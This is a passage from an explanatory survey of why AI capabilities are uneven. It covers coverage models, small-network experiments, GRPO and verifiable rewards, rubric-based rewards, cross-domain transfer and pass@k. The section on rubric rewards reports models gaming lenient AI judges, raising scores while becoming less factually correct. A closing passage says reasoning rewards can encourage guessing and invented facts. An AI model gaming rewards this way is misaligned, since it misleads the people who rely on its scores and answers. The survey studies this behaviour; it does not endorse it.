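Suppose a walker on the bridge will accept an average span of up to 6 metres, which corresponds to q = 1. Crossing looks worthwhile going by the ordinary average of 5 metres, but at the experienced average of 6.8 metres it is worth −0.13. If the walker could see the pylons and used only the short spans, which make up a fifth of all crossings, each of those crossings would be worth 0.67 on average and the bridge would be worth 0.13 overall. An AI that is a bad tool for someone who uses it for everything can therefore be a good one for someone who knows where it fails.

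Real users are somewhere in between, since they learn from experience which tasks they can safely give an AI. Gans points out that this knowledge can go out of date. People who stop giving an AI the tasks it once failed get no evidence that a newer version can do them.

#### What the model leaves out

Real tasks differ along many dimensions, not just one. Gans shows that with more dimensions, users still spend too much time in the large empty regions, but the factor of two need not hold. The basic version also places knowledge at random, so developers cannot choose what to train. The extension relaxes this, but a developer's options in it are still far simpler than in a real training programme.

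The assumption about users matters more. The inspection paradox requires tasks to arrive evenly along the line, but people may mostly ask about subjects that are also common in the training data. They would then meet fewer long gaps than the model predicts. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, states more generally that an organisation's losses exceed what a benchmark suggests exactly when the AI is worst at the tasks the organisation uses it for most. Whether this happens could vary between companies using the same AI.

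The model also assumes that the AI is always right at known points and makes the best possible estimate everywhere else. If so, new knowledge would never make an answer less reliable, but the small language model got worse at "himself" as it trained.

Finally, the line doesn't rank tasks by human difficulty, so the model explains why performance varies between similar tasks but not why an AI would fail at tasks people find easy. λ stands for anything that improves coverage, including more data, larger models and better search tools, so nobody can simply measure it in a chatbot. Gans's results are best read as showing what uneven coverage could do. They do not estimate how much of the jaggedness in real systems it causes.

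### A puzzle solver that fails on easy boards

Bhatia's language model for the 15 puzzle solved almost every random board but failed on boards that were one move from the solution or already solved. Bhatia generated all of the model's training data, so the gaps in that data are unusually easy to see.

The model used only 17 symbols: one for each of the 15 tiles, one for the empty square and a full stop for the end of the game. Each training example started with 16 symbols describing the board, followed by the tile to slide at each step. The model mostly chose impossible moves before training, but afterwards it made the same moves as the solving program on 2,996 of the 3,000 test boards. It solved two of the other four by a different route and failed on the remaining two. The model can't have memorised the answers, because the million training boards were only about 0.00001% of all possible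 arrangements.

Most random boards take at least 30 moves to solve, and the model was nearly perfect on these. Its success rate fell sharply on boards that take fewer moves. The 3,000 test boards were unlikely to reveal this, because boards that can be solved in 20 moves or fewer are so rare that the test had only about a one in a thousand chance of including even one.

The training data included a million examples of how to finish a near-solved board, because every solution passes through one just before its last move. But almost none of the examples started from such a board. The model seems to have learned to continue the program's solutions without learning that the same position needs the same move wherever it appears. A person would see the same board in both cases, but the two may be far apart on Gans's line for the model. Whether the training data covers a task therefore depends on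 which cases are similar for the model, which users can't easily guess.

Large language models are unlikely to fail for quite the same reason. Their training data contains plenty of easy material, they learn many tasks that may support one another, and their developers can add examples when users find a weakness. But for a model of any size, a high score on typical inputs is weak evidence of how it will perform on inputs that the test almost never includes. The puzzle model was also almost certain of its first wrong moves, so its confidence gave no warning of the failure.

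### Failures that coverage does not explain

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) tested whether a network can have uneven skills for reasons other than gaps in its data. The networks were tiny, with about 40,000 parameters, and learned to predict a game whose correct probabilities are known exactly.

Each board in the game has five slots and four weights, and each weight goes into one of the slots. A board is low if the weights in its first slot total 12 or less, high if they total 24 or more, and neutral otherwise. The game also has a hidden switch, which is off at the start. A high board turns it on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board doesn't change it. While the switch is off, the next board has a 50% chance of being low, a 25% chance of being neutral and a 25% chance of being high. While it is on, the chances of low and high are swapped.

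The network receives the weights and must output the probabilities for the next board. To do this, it must calculate the total in the first slot and track the switch across earlier boards. Tsiokos trained it only to predict these probabilities, without giving it the totals.

The networks learned the part of the arithmetic that the game required. Tsiokos used a probe, a simple program that estimates a quantity from a network's internal state. The share of boards on which the probe could read the first slot's total rose from 26–37% before training to 97–98% afterwards. For the other four slots, it fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. In a different version of the game that required all five totals, the probe could read all five after training.

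#### Good averages, bad cases

The networks' predictions were excellent on average, with an error of at most 0.0003 bits on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. A predictor that knew the current board perfectly but ignored earlier ones would have an error of 0.0135 bits.

Tsiokos then constructed 576 sequences of boards to look for failures. On the worst of them, each network put about 25 percentage points of probability on the wrong outcomes. The correct predictions for the two switch positions differ by the same amount, so each network did about as badly as if it had mistaken one switch position for the other.

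In a later round of training, Tsiokos checked all 24,435 possible sets of slot totals. Three networks responded to 58, 328 and 87 of them as if the board belonged to the wrong category. Of these 473 errors, 433 were on boards whose first slot was within one unit of 12 or 24, although only about 4% of boards are that close. The networks tended to fail where nearly identical totals, such as 12 and 13, require different responses.

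Rarity doesn't explain these failures well. The rules of the game imply that boards this close to a cutoff made up roughly a fifth of the training examples. Tsiokos also tried adding more boards at the cutoffs, but this didn't consistently help.

#### Changing one thing at a time

Other changes had clearer effects. In each comparison below, Tsiokos trained three networks with and three without a single change, and counted how many of the 24,435 boards each one misread:

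| Change | Misread without it | Misread with it |
|---|---|---|
| Train on exact probabilities instead of one random outcome | 58, 328, 87 | 2, 1, 149 |
| Feed the totals the network has worked out into its prediction | 331, 725, 637 | 117, 43, 39 |
| Supply exact totals as separate on-off signals instead of fractions | 317, 121, 10 | 0, 0, 2 |

The first change removed the randomness from the training targets. It nearly eliminated the errors in two networks but made the third worse, so that randomness is at most part of the cause.

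The second comparison used networks that had also learned to report the totals. They reported most totals correctly, but their predictions often did not reflect those totals until Tsiokos connected the two. In the third comparison, every network received perfect totals, and only the format differed. Within each of these comparisons, the training boards were the same, so coverage can't explain the difference.

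Further training could also destroy a skill. Tsiokos started with networks that could add up all 1,555 possible sequences of weights in a slot, then trained them on the prediction alone. After a single update, three networks got only 393, 5 and 518 of the sequences right. When Tsiokos stopped the prediction training from altering the part that did the adding, that part still got every sequence right. Shu and Wei's *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) proposes a related theory in which skills compete for a limited amount of training. The paper is mostly mathematical, though, and Tsiokos's experiment does not establish that competition caused the networks to lose the skill.

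Many of the failures remain unexplained. Tsiokos examined 42 sequences on which the later networks did badly. In 20 of them the network had misread the current board, and in three it had trouble carrying information from one board to the next. The other 19 failures had no clear cause. Some networks with perfect totals still failed at least one of the tests.

These results show that a network can have plenty of relevant data, and even the right intermediate answer, and still get the final answer wrong. The experiment used only three networks for each condition and one kind of game, so it can't show how often large models fail in the same ways. It would be hard to repeat with large models because researchers rarely know which intermediate answers those models need. Tsiokos suggests that researchers start with a step they already understand, then check whether the model uses it to produce its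 answers and whether further training preserves it.

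## How reinforcement learning raises some skills more than others

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves a model most on tasks that a program can check, that the model already gets right some of the time, and that developers have chosen to train it on. Tasks that people find equally hard can differ in all these ways, so RLVR can make a model's skills more uneven than they were after pretraining.

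### One step of training

A leading RLVR algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe and test. The model makes several attempts at one problem, choosing its words partly at random so that the attempts differ. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software then calculates each attempt's advantage, which is how far its reward lies from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

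advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Finally, the software adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Larger advantages produce larger adjustments, up to a limit that keeps any one update from changing the model too much.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Right attempts are 0.75 above the average and wrong ones 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is √[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8] = 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The same calculation gives these advantages for other results:

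| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. (In practice the software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.)

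### Why some tasks get more practice

The calculation requires rewards, so RLVR can't be used on a task that no program can check. A model may still improve at such a task if skills carry over from other training, which the next section examines.

Among checkable tasks, the model's starting ability matters. If the model has a chance p of solving a problem, all K attempts in a group will be wrong with probability (1 − p)^K. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates this for groups of 16. At a 10% chance of success, every attempt is wrong in 18.5% of groups, and at 20% this falls to 2.8%. At a 1% chance, the same formula gives 85%.

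Suppose people find two kinds of problem equally hard, but the model solves the first kind 20% of the time and the second 1% of the time. About 97% of groups of attempts give a signal for the first kind, compared with 15% for the second. When the second kind does give a signal, it is a poor one because it rests on one or two attempts that happened to succeed, as *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) points out. Training can therefore widen the initial gap. But once the model always solves the first kind, that kind stops giving a signal, and the second may catch up if the model solves it often enough to learn.

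He et al. trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found that 28% to 45% of groups had identical rewards, and so provided no signal. Across 245 training runs, the share of these groups early in training accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. Some of that relationship probably reflects differences in problem difficulty and model size between runs.

This comes from comparing attempts with their group's average, not from reinforcement learning in general. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the comparison with a fixed score of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so every group provides a training signal. But when all the attempts are wrong, the model learns only what to avoid, so a model that almost never finds a right answer still learns little about what one looks like.

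Developers also decide which problems to include. A training environment consists of tasks, a setting in which the model can attempt them, and a way to score the results. Someone has to build each environment, and developers have more reason to build one for a skill that customers will pay for. A model may therefore get no practice at a task that is easy to check and within its reach, because nobody built an environment for it.

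### Karpathy's explanation of the peaks

Andrej Karpathy, who popularised the phrase "jagged intelligence", makes the best-known version of this argument in *Verifiability*, a post from November 2025. He argues that AI can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and have each one scored automatically. Mathematics, code and puzzles meet these conditions. For creative or strategic work, and for tasks that mix common sense with knowledge of a situation, developers have to either hope that skills generalise from other tasks or use weaker methods such as imitation.

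In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) writes that models "spike" in ability near the domains where reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) is possible. Part of the reason is that RLVR's objective rewards support much longer training runs than supervised fine-tuning or training on human preferences, which Karpathy describes as short stages. He credits most of the progress in 2025 to longer RL runs on models of roughly the same size.

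He also argues that because benchmarks are checkable tasks, developers end up building training environments that resemble them. A model may then do well on exactly what a benchmark tests and worse on similar tasks.

In a 2026 talk hosted by the investment firm Sequoia, Karpathy put more weight on developers' choices. He attributed jaggedness to "some combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care'", according to the edited transcript he posted online in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026). The post also includes a formula that multiplies verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. Karpathy discloses that a language model wrote that part of the post, and the formula does not appear in the transcript.

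One of the talk's examples is chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. Karpathy attributes this to a large amount of chess data that OpenAI added to pretraining. If he is right, the example shows that developers' choices matter, but it isn't an example of RLVR improving a skill. Another example is counting the letters in "strawberry", which models got wrong until developers fixed it. A program can check a letter count instantly, so the models didn't fail because the answer was hard to verify.

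The analogue clocks in the AI Index are another example. A program can generate any number of clock faces labelled with the correct time, yet the best model read only about half of the clocks correctly. Verifiability makes intensive training possible but does not predict which skills will get it. Adding the condition that "labs care" helps explain which skills do, but it makes the theory hard to test. Outsiders rarely know what a company trained on, so they can explain almost any strength or weakness afterwards by saying that the lab did or did not care about it.

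Karpathy's complaint about AI-written code fits the theory better. He finds that the code often works but is bloated, repetitive and brittle. He could not get models to simplify a small program for training language models as far as he wanted. Software tests check whether code works, not whether it is elegant. He suspects that training doesn't reward elegance, or doesn't reward it well enough, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to adding such a reward. But this is an experienced engineer's interpretation, and he does not compare models trained with and without particular rewards.

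### Adding skills one at a time

If models improved mainly at what they practised, developers would have to keep adding skills. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that they were doing this, and described a supply chain of companies building environments to teach AI models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared spending billions of dollars on experts' questions and example answers to building expert systems, an earlier approach in which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge directly into software.

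Patel thought this approach made sense only if human-like learning was still some way off. People don't rehearse every program they might one day use, because they can learn on the job. If models could soon do the same, training them on Excel in advance would be pointless. Patel accepted that it would still be more efficient to teach a model once to use browsers and other common tools than to have every copy learn separately, but did not accept this for the many skills specific to one company.

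Patel gave the example of a biologist who had to judge whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that building a separate training process for every such task would not be worthwhile.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he thought it would arrive sooner, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was progress in mathematics, where AI had just solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

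Patel agreed that progress had favoured the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples, over inventing new theories. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still called GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" that could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor. His new argument was that AI research also has many checkable measures of success, so an uneven model could still speed up the invention of more general ones.

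Cindy Wu objected that most of the work lies in first turning a vague goal into a measure that models can't game. Patel replied that good general measures exist, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. He also pointed out that developers first developed reasoning models using school mathematics and simple code, and that these models are now useful in many fields. This shows that the method is general, but developers may still have had to apply it to each new field separately.

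#### A broader mix of tasks

Training on enough different tasks might produce general skill, much as pretraining on varied text produced broad knowledge. A reader commenting on Patel's 2025 essay argued this and added that AI agents could eventually identify their own weaknesses and build training environments to fix them. If agents could do this, developers would no longer have to be so selective about which tasks to train on.

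Millidge is more hopeful than his comparison with expert systems might suggest. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a discussion published in September, he described a future in which AI is extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or environment but still falls short in the real world. He thought this unlikely, because skills learned through reinforcement learning already generalise in practice.

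### Rewards for open-ended work

The strongest objection to the verifiability theory is that developers can also create rewards for work that no program can check. Karpathy accepts this, and suggests that a "council" of language models could judge even writing. Reward models, which learn from people's choices between answers, already provide such rewards. But Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Rubrics as Rewards* that these models need many comparisons and tend to respond to superficial features such as length and formatting. They propose using a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question.

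In this method, a strong language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential (weight 1), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). Another language model judges which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

For example, a rubric for a question about a sudden, severe headache might include:

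| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to get emergency care | 1 | Yes |
| Mentions a possible bleed in the brain | 1 | No |
| Asks about other symptoms | 0.7 | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | No |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | Yes |

This answer earns 2.6 out of a possible 3.9, or 0.67. GRPO can then compare it with other answers to the same question, just as it compares right and wrong solutions to a mathematics problem. Ordinary RLVR is the special case in which the rubric has one criterion that a program can check. Partial credit also gives the model more to learn from, because several imperfect answers will often earn different rewards.

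Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that uses rubrics written by doctors. The model scored 35.9% after training with rubrics written using a reference answer for each question, and 32.0% when the rubrics were written without reference answers. Without rubrics, it scored 23.9% when the judge rated answers from 1 to 10, and 31.7% when the judge could also see a reference answer. Rubrics and reference answers each raised the score, and using both raised it most. In the rubric runs, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating, which generally worked better than adding up the weights of the rubric's criteria.

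Rubric training also helped on a multiple-choice science test, so the gains were not limited to tests graded with rubrics. Rubrics can supplement checkable rewards as well as replace them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, cites work in which combining the two worked better than using either alone.

#### How models game a rubric

A model can raise its rubric score without writing better answers, for example by exploiting a judge that gives credit too easily. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this by training a model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models more advanced than the judges then checked their decisions.

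With the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. The weak judge often accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or were merely on the right topic. With the stronger judge, the rejection rate for medical criteria stayed between 15% and 21%. Gunjal and colleagues used the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, for both training and evaluation, so their gains may partly come from criteria it wrongly credited.

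Training also stops helping sooner when the judge is weak. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving. If developers can train longer on mathematics before higher rewards stop reflecting better answers, models may remain better at mathematics even when every task has some kind of reward.

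A better judge does not fix an incomplete rubric. If the answer about the headache also contained an invented statistic, it would still earn 0.67, because no criterion covers that mistake. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of poor answers that earn full reward because the rubric is flawed.

Mahmoud and colleagues found the same weakness in the medical model trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Rubric training therefore made the model more uneven within a single task.

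The likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded including something, while 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. HealthBench also gives most of its weight (76.1%) to including things, so a higher HealthBench score does not prove that the answers are better overall. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the panel consisted of AI models, which may miss the same problems the judges miss.

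Developers can make rubrics harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the model can't rely on the same criteria each time. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and raised scores from a stricter judge by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. These gains are modest, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters. The method also doesn't help with errors that the full rubric misses, because training still doesn't penalize them.

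## Whether training on mathematics and code helps or harms other skills

In controlled experiments, training a model on mathematics or code has improved its other skills, left them unchanged or made them worse. Improvement is the most common result after reinforcement learning, but it is patchy and doesn't necessarily make the model's abilities more even.

Suppose a model scores 60% on mathematics and 40% on logic puzzles, and training on mathematics raises the first score to 80%. If the puzzle score stays at 40%, the gap doubles from 20 points to 40, and if it falls, the gap grows further. If the puzzle score rises to 50%, both skills have improved but the gap has still grown, to 30 points. The gap shrinks only if the puzzle score rises more than the mathematics score. Training on the weaker skill instead can narrow the gap even if the stronger skill doesn't change. These comparisons are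 rough because points on different tests aren't equivalent.

### Which skills improve

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared training on six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (such as predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables. They used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy of each model on each subject, using 3,000 examples, and another copy on all 18,000 examples.

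Qwen improved at mathematics, code and science even when it trained on something else, but it improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless it trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining included so much mathematics, code and science that almost any reinforcement learning could bring out those skills. They did not vary the pretraining data to test this. If they are right, transfer mostly helps skills that pretraining already covered well, and would do little to improve a model's weak ones.

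Training on other subjects helped more on easier tests of mathematics and code than on hard ones. The results may look slightly too good, because the researchers reported each copy at the point in training when its average score across all the tests was highest. If a copy's other skills declined after that point, the results would not show the full decline.

The copy trained on all six subjects did about as well in each one as the specialist copies, and sometimes better. It had as many examples per subject as the specialists did, so the subjects did not seem to interfere with one another. A specialist can still be very uneven. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained from the same 32-billion-parameter model with a focus on mathematics, scored 47.5% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition but 0.5% on zebra puzzles, which involve working out who lives where from a list of clues. Cheng and colleagues' model,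 trained on a larger mixture that included such puzzles, scored 34.9% on AIME 2024 and 45.2% on the puzzles.

Harder training problems made the trade-off worse. Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model for 200 steps on either all their mathematics data or mainly the harder problems. The harder set raised its AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered its score on HumanEval, a test of simple programming, from 82.3% to 73.1%. HumanEval accuracy fell sharply after about 100 steps. Scores fell 3 points on one test of tables and rose 3.5 points on another. These tests had at most 200 questions each, so the smaller differences may be noise.

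#### Puzzles and games

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, found larger transfer between subjects. Their library contains more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on one category each and tested them on others:

| Trained on | Tested on | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
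| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Logic | Graphs | 19.8 | 28.9 |
| Logic | Games | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Algebra | ARC (abstract grid patterns) | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Games | ARC (abstract grid patterns) | 6.5 | 4.3 |

Some of these gains probably came from learning to format answers correctly. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that another small model did badly even on easy algebra in Reasoning Gym because it put its answers in the wrong tags. Stojanovski and colleagues rewarded correct formatting during training, and rewards jumped at the start as the models learned the format.

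Formatting may not explain all of the improvement, because some of it carried over to an outside benchmark. After training on Reasoning Gym's mathematics, the Qwen model went from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, though it gained only half a point on the easier GSM8K. The benefit also varied by model. A Llama model of the same size gained only 1.1 points on MATH and half a point on GSM8K from the same training.

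Training on games can improve general puzzle-solving more than training on mathematics does. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks, 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems, then tested them on 3,100 Reasoning Gym questions. The original model scored 56.0%, and the copies scored 63.5% after games, 62.3% after mathematics and 59.0% after code. The advantage of games over mathematics was plausibly between 0.4 and 2.0 points. That range accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. Changes on separate tests of mathematics and software engineering were inconclusive.

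### From checkable tasks to conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether training on checkable tasks also improves open-ended skills, and the reverse, with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model that had been through pretraining but no later training as an assistant. They used the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each time, and changed only the prompts and the source of the reward. The last two columns are conversation tests in which another language model compares answers and picks the better one:

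| Training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

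Training on chat improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did, except on the hardest competition problems. But training on mathematics with checked answers improved chat less than training on chat did, with less than half of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 and about 70% of the gain on Arena-Hard.

More checkable data did not seem to help. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Using a reward model on mathematics prompts also added little, presumably because solutions to a competition problem differ less in style and helpfulness. The largest gains in conversation needed both open-ended prompts and a reward model.

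Yin and colleagues suggest that chat training may have improved performance in mathematics because the reward model had learned to recognise good reasoning. If so, the training was more closely related to mathematics than it looks.

Mathematics training raised the model's Arena-Hard score by 37.7 raw points and its MATH500 score by only 8.2, so it may have made this model's skills more even. But the model started out very bad at conversation, and almost any training that taught it to answer questions properly would have helped. A finished chatbot has much less to gain this way.

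### Why imitation can do more damage

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. The examples for supervised fine-tuning were correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Each figure below is the average of four tests:

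| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

"Other reasoning" covers science, code, planning and medicine, and "other tasks" includes following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. The paper reports 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.

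Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both improved reasoning, but supervised fine-tuning more than halved the average on other tasks. Reinforcement learning raised all three averages. Mathematics gained the most, and because it had been the model's weakest group, the averages ended up closer together.

A few tests account for much of the transfer. The score on the planning test rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, and without that test, the gain in other reasoning would be 9.5 points instead of 20.8. The instruction-following score barely changed, from 69.2% to 70.0%. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 released models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning kept their other skills better, though the models also differed in many other ways.

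*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation. A model can usually learn a new task in many ways, some of which change its behaviour more than others. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it already tends to give, so its behaviour usually changes little. Learning to imitate someone else's answers can change it much more. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this change by comparing the probabilities that the original and trained models gave to answers on the new task. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, the size of the change accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the models forgot.

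This suggests that the damage comes from imitating unfamiliar text, not from imitation itself. *ROSS* (2026) provides some support, finding that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored higher on code and instruction-following tests after imitating its own correct solutions to mathematics problems.

Supervised fine-tuning had an even worse result in Yin and colleagues' experiment. After they fine-tuned their model to imitate 5,000 mathematics solutions, its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 43.4% to 10.1%. But its score on MATH500, a mathematics test, also fell, from 71.6% to 65.8%, so the training seems to have harmed the model in general and is weak evidence of a trade-off between subjects.

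### Whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions

Most of these scores measure how often a model is right on a single attempt. A model can raise its score by learning to solve new problems or by becoming more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between these using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

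Suppose a test has two problems. The original model solves the first one 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. The average scores are:

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16% | 42% | 64% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model looks almost three times as good as the original, but with 256 attempts, the original nearly always solves both problems while the trained model can solve only one.

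Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, code and problems with pictures. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, the share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

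With so many attempts, some right answers could be lucky guesses. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to 25 GSM8K questions that the original model rarely solved. For 24 of them, at least one attempt used sound reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more frequent but does not add new ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same in a smaller model. The original model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards.

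Training on other subjects improves a model's mathematics, perhaps because the model can already solve many mathematics problems some of the time. If so, it may only need to become more reliable, and practice at any kind of careful reasoning might help. Such practice would probably help less in a subject the model can hardly do at all.

#### Replies from longer and more controlled training

ProRL, a 2025 paper, argued that a model trained for much longer can solve problems that the original model can't solve even in many attempts. In a separate report, the same NVIDIA team (Liu, Diao and colleagues) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours. Its scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in code and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The report does not give pass@k, and part of the puzzle gain came from formatting. The model often made little progress on harder puzzle types,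 such as abstract patterns and games, even though it had trained on them.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied the question using a small model whose pretraining data they controlled completely. The model learned an invented language in which certain strings of letters can be replaced by a single letter. They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a target letter, but capped the length of its answers so that it could not solve the hardest puzzles one replacement at a time. The original model solved none of the puzzles in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve puzzles like these within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine several replacements into one valid step.

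Training Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits produced a similar result. The trained model solved 57 of 160 hard circuits within 16 attempts, while the starting version rarely solved any in 1,024. The starting version could already simplify 39 of 40 circuits when the length limit left enough room, so the model had learned a shorter way to do something it could already do. On seven of the nine circuits used to test for it, the trained model also applied a shortcut that training had never required.

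Reinforcement learning did not reliably produce the shortcuts when the small model had rarely seen several replacements in a row during pretraining. *Select and Improve* (2026) similarly reports that models that had learned to reason only forwards or only backwards did not pick up the other strategy during reinforcement learning, and stopped improving on problems that needed it.

Cheng and colleagues found that the answer also depends on the task and the size of the model. On AIME, their 7-billion-parameter model fell behind its original version at 64 attempts, but the 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead at every number of attempts. On zebra puzzles, both models solved more than their original versions. So Yue and colleagues' result does not always hold. Reinforcement learning can build new skills from parts that a model already has, but it seems much less able to supply missing ones.

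### Invented facts

Some released models seem to invent facts more often after being trained to reason. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared pairs of related models, such as DeepSeek-V3 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Across three tests, models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, or on long worked solutions, invented facts much more often than their counterparts. Most of the mistakes came from wrong steps in the reasoning, which go unchecked when training rewards only the final answer. Such a reward can also encourage guessing if "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score 0, because a guess might be right and can't lower the score.

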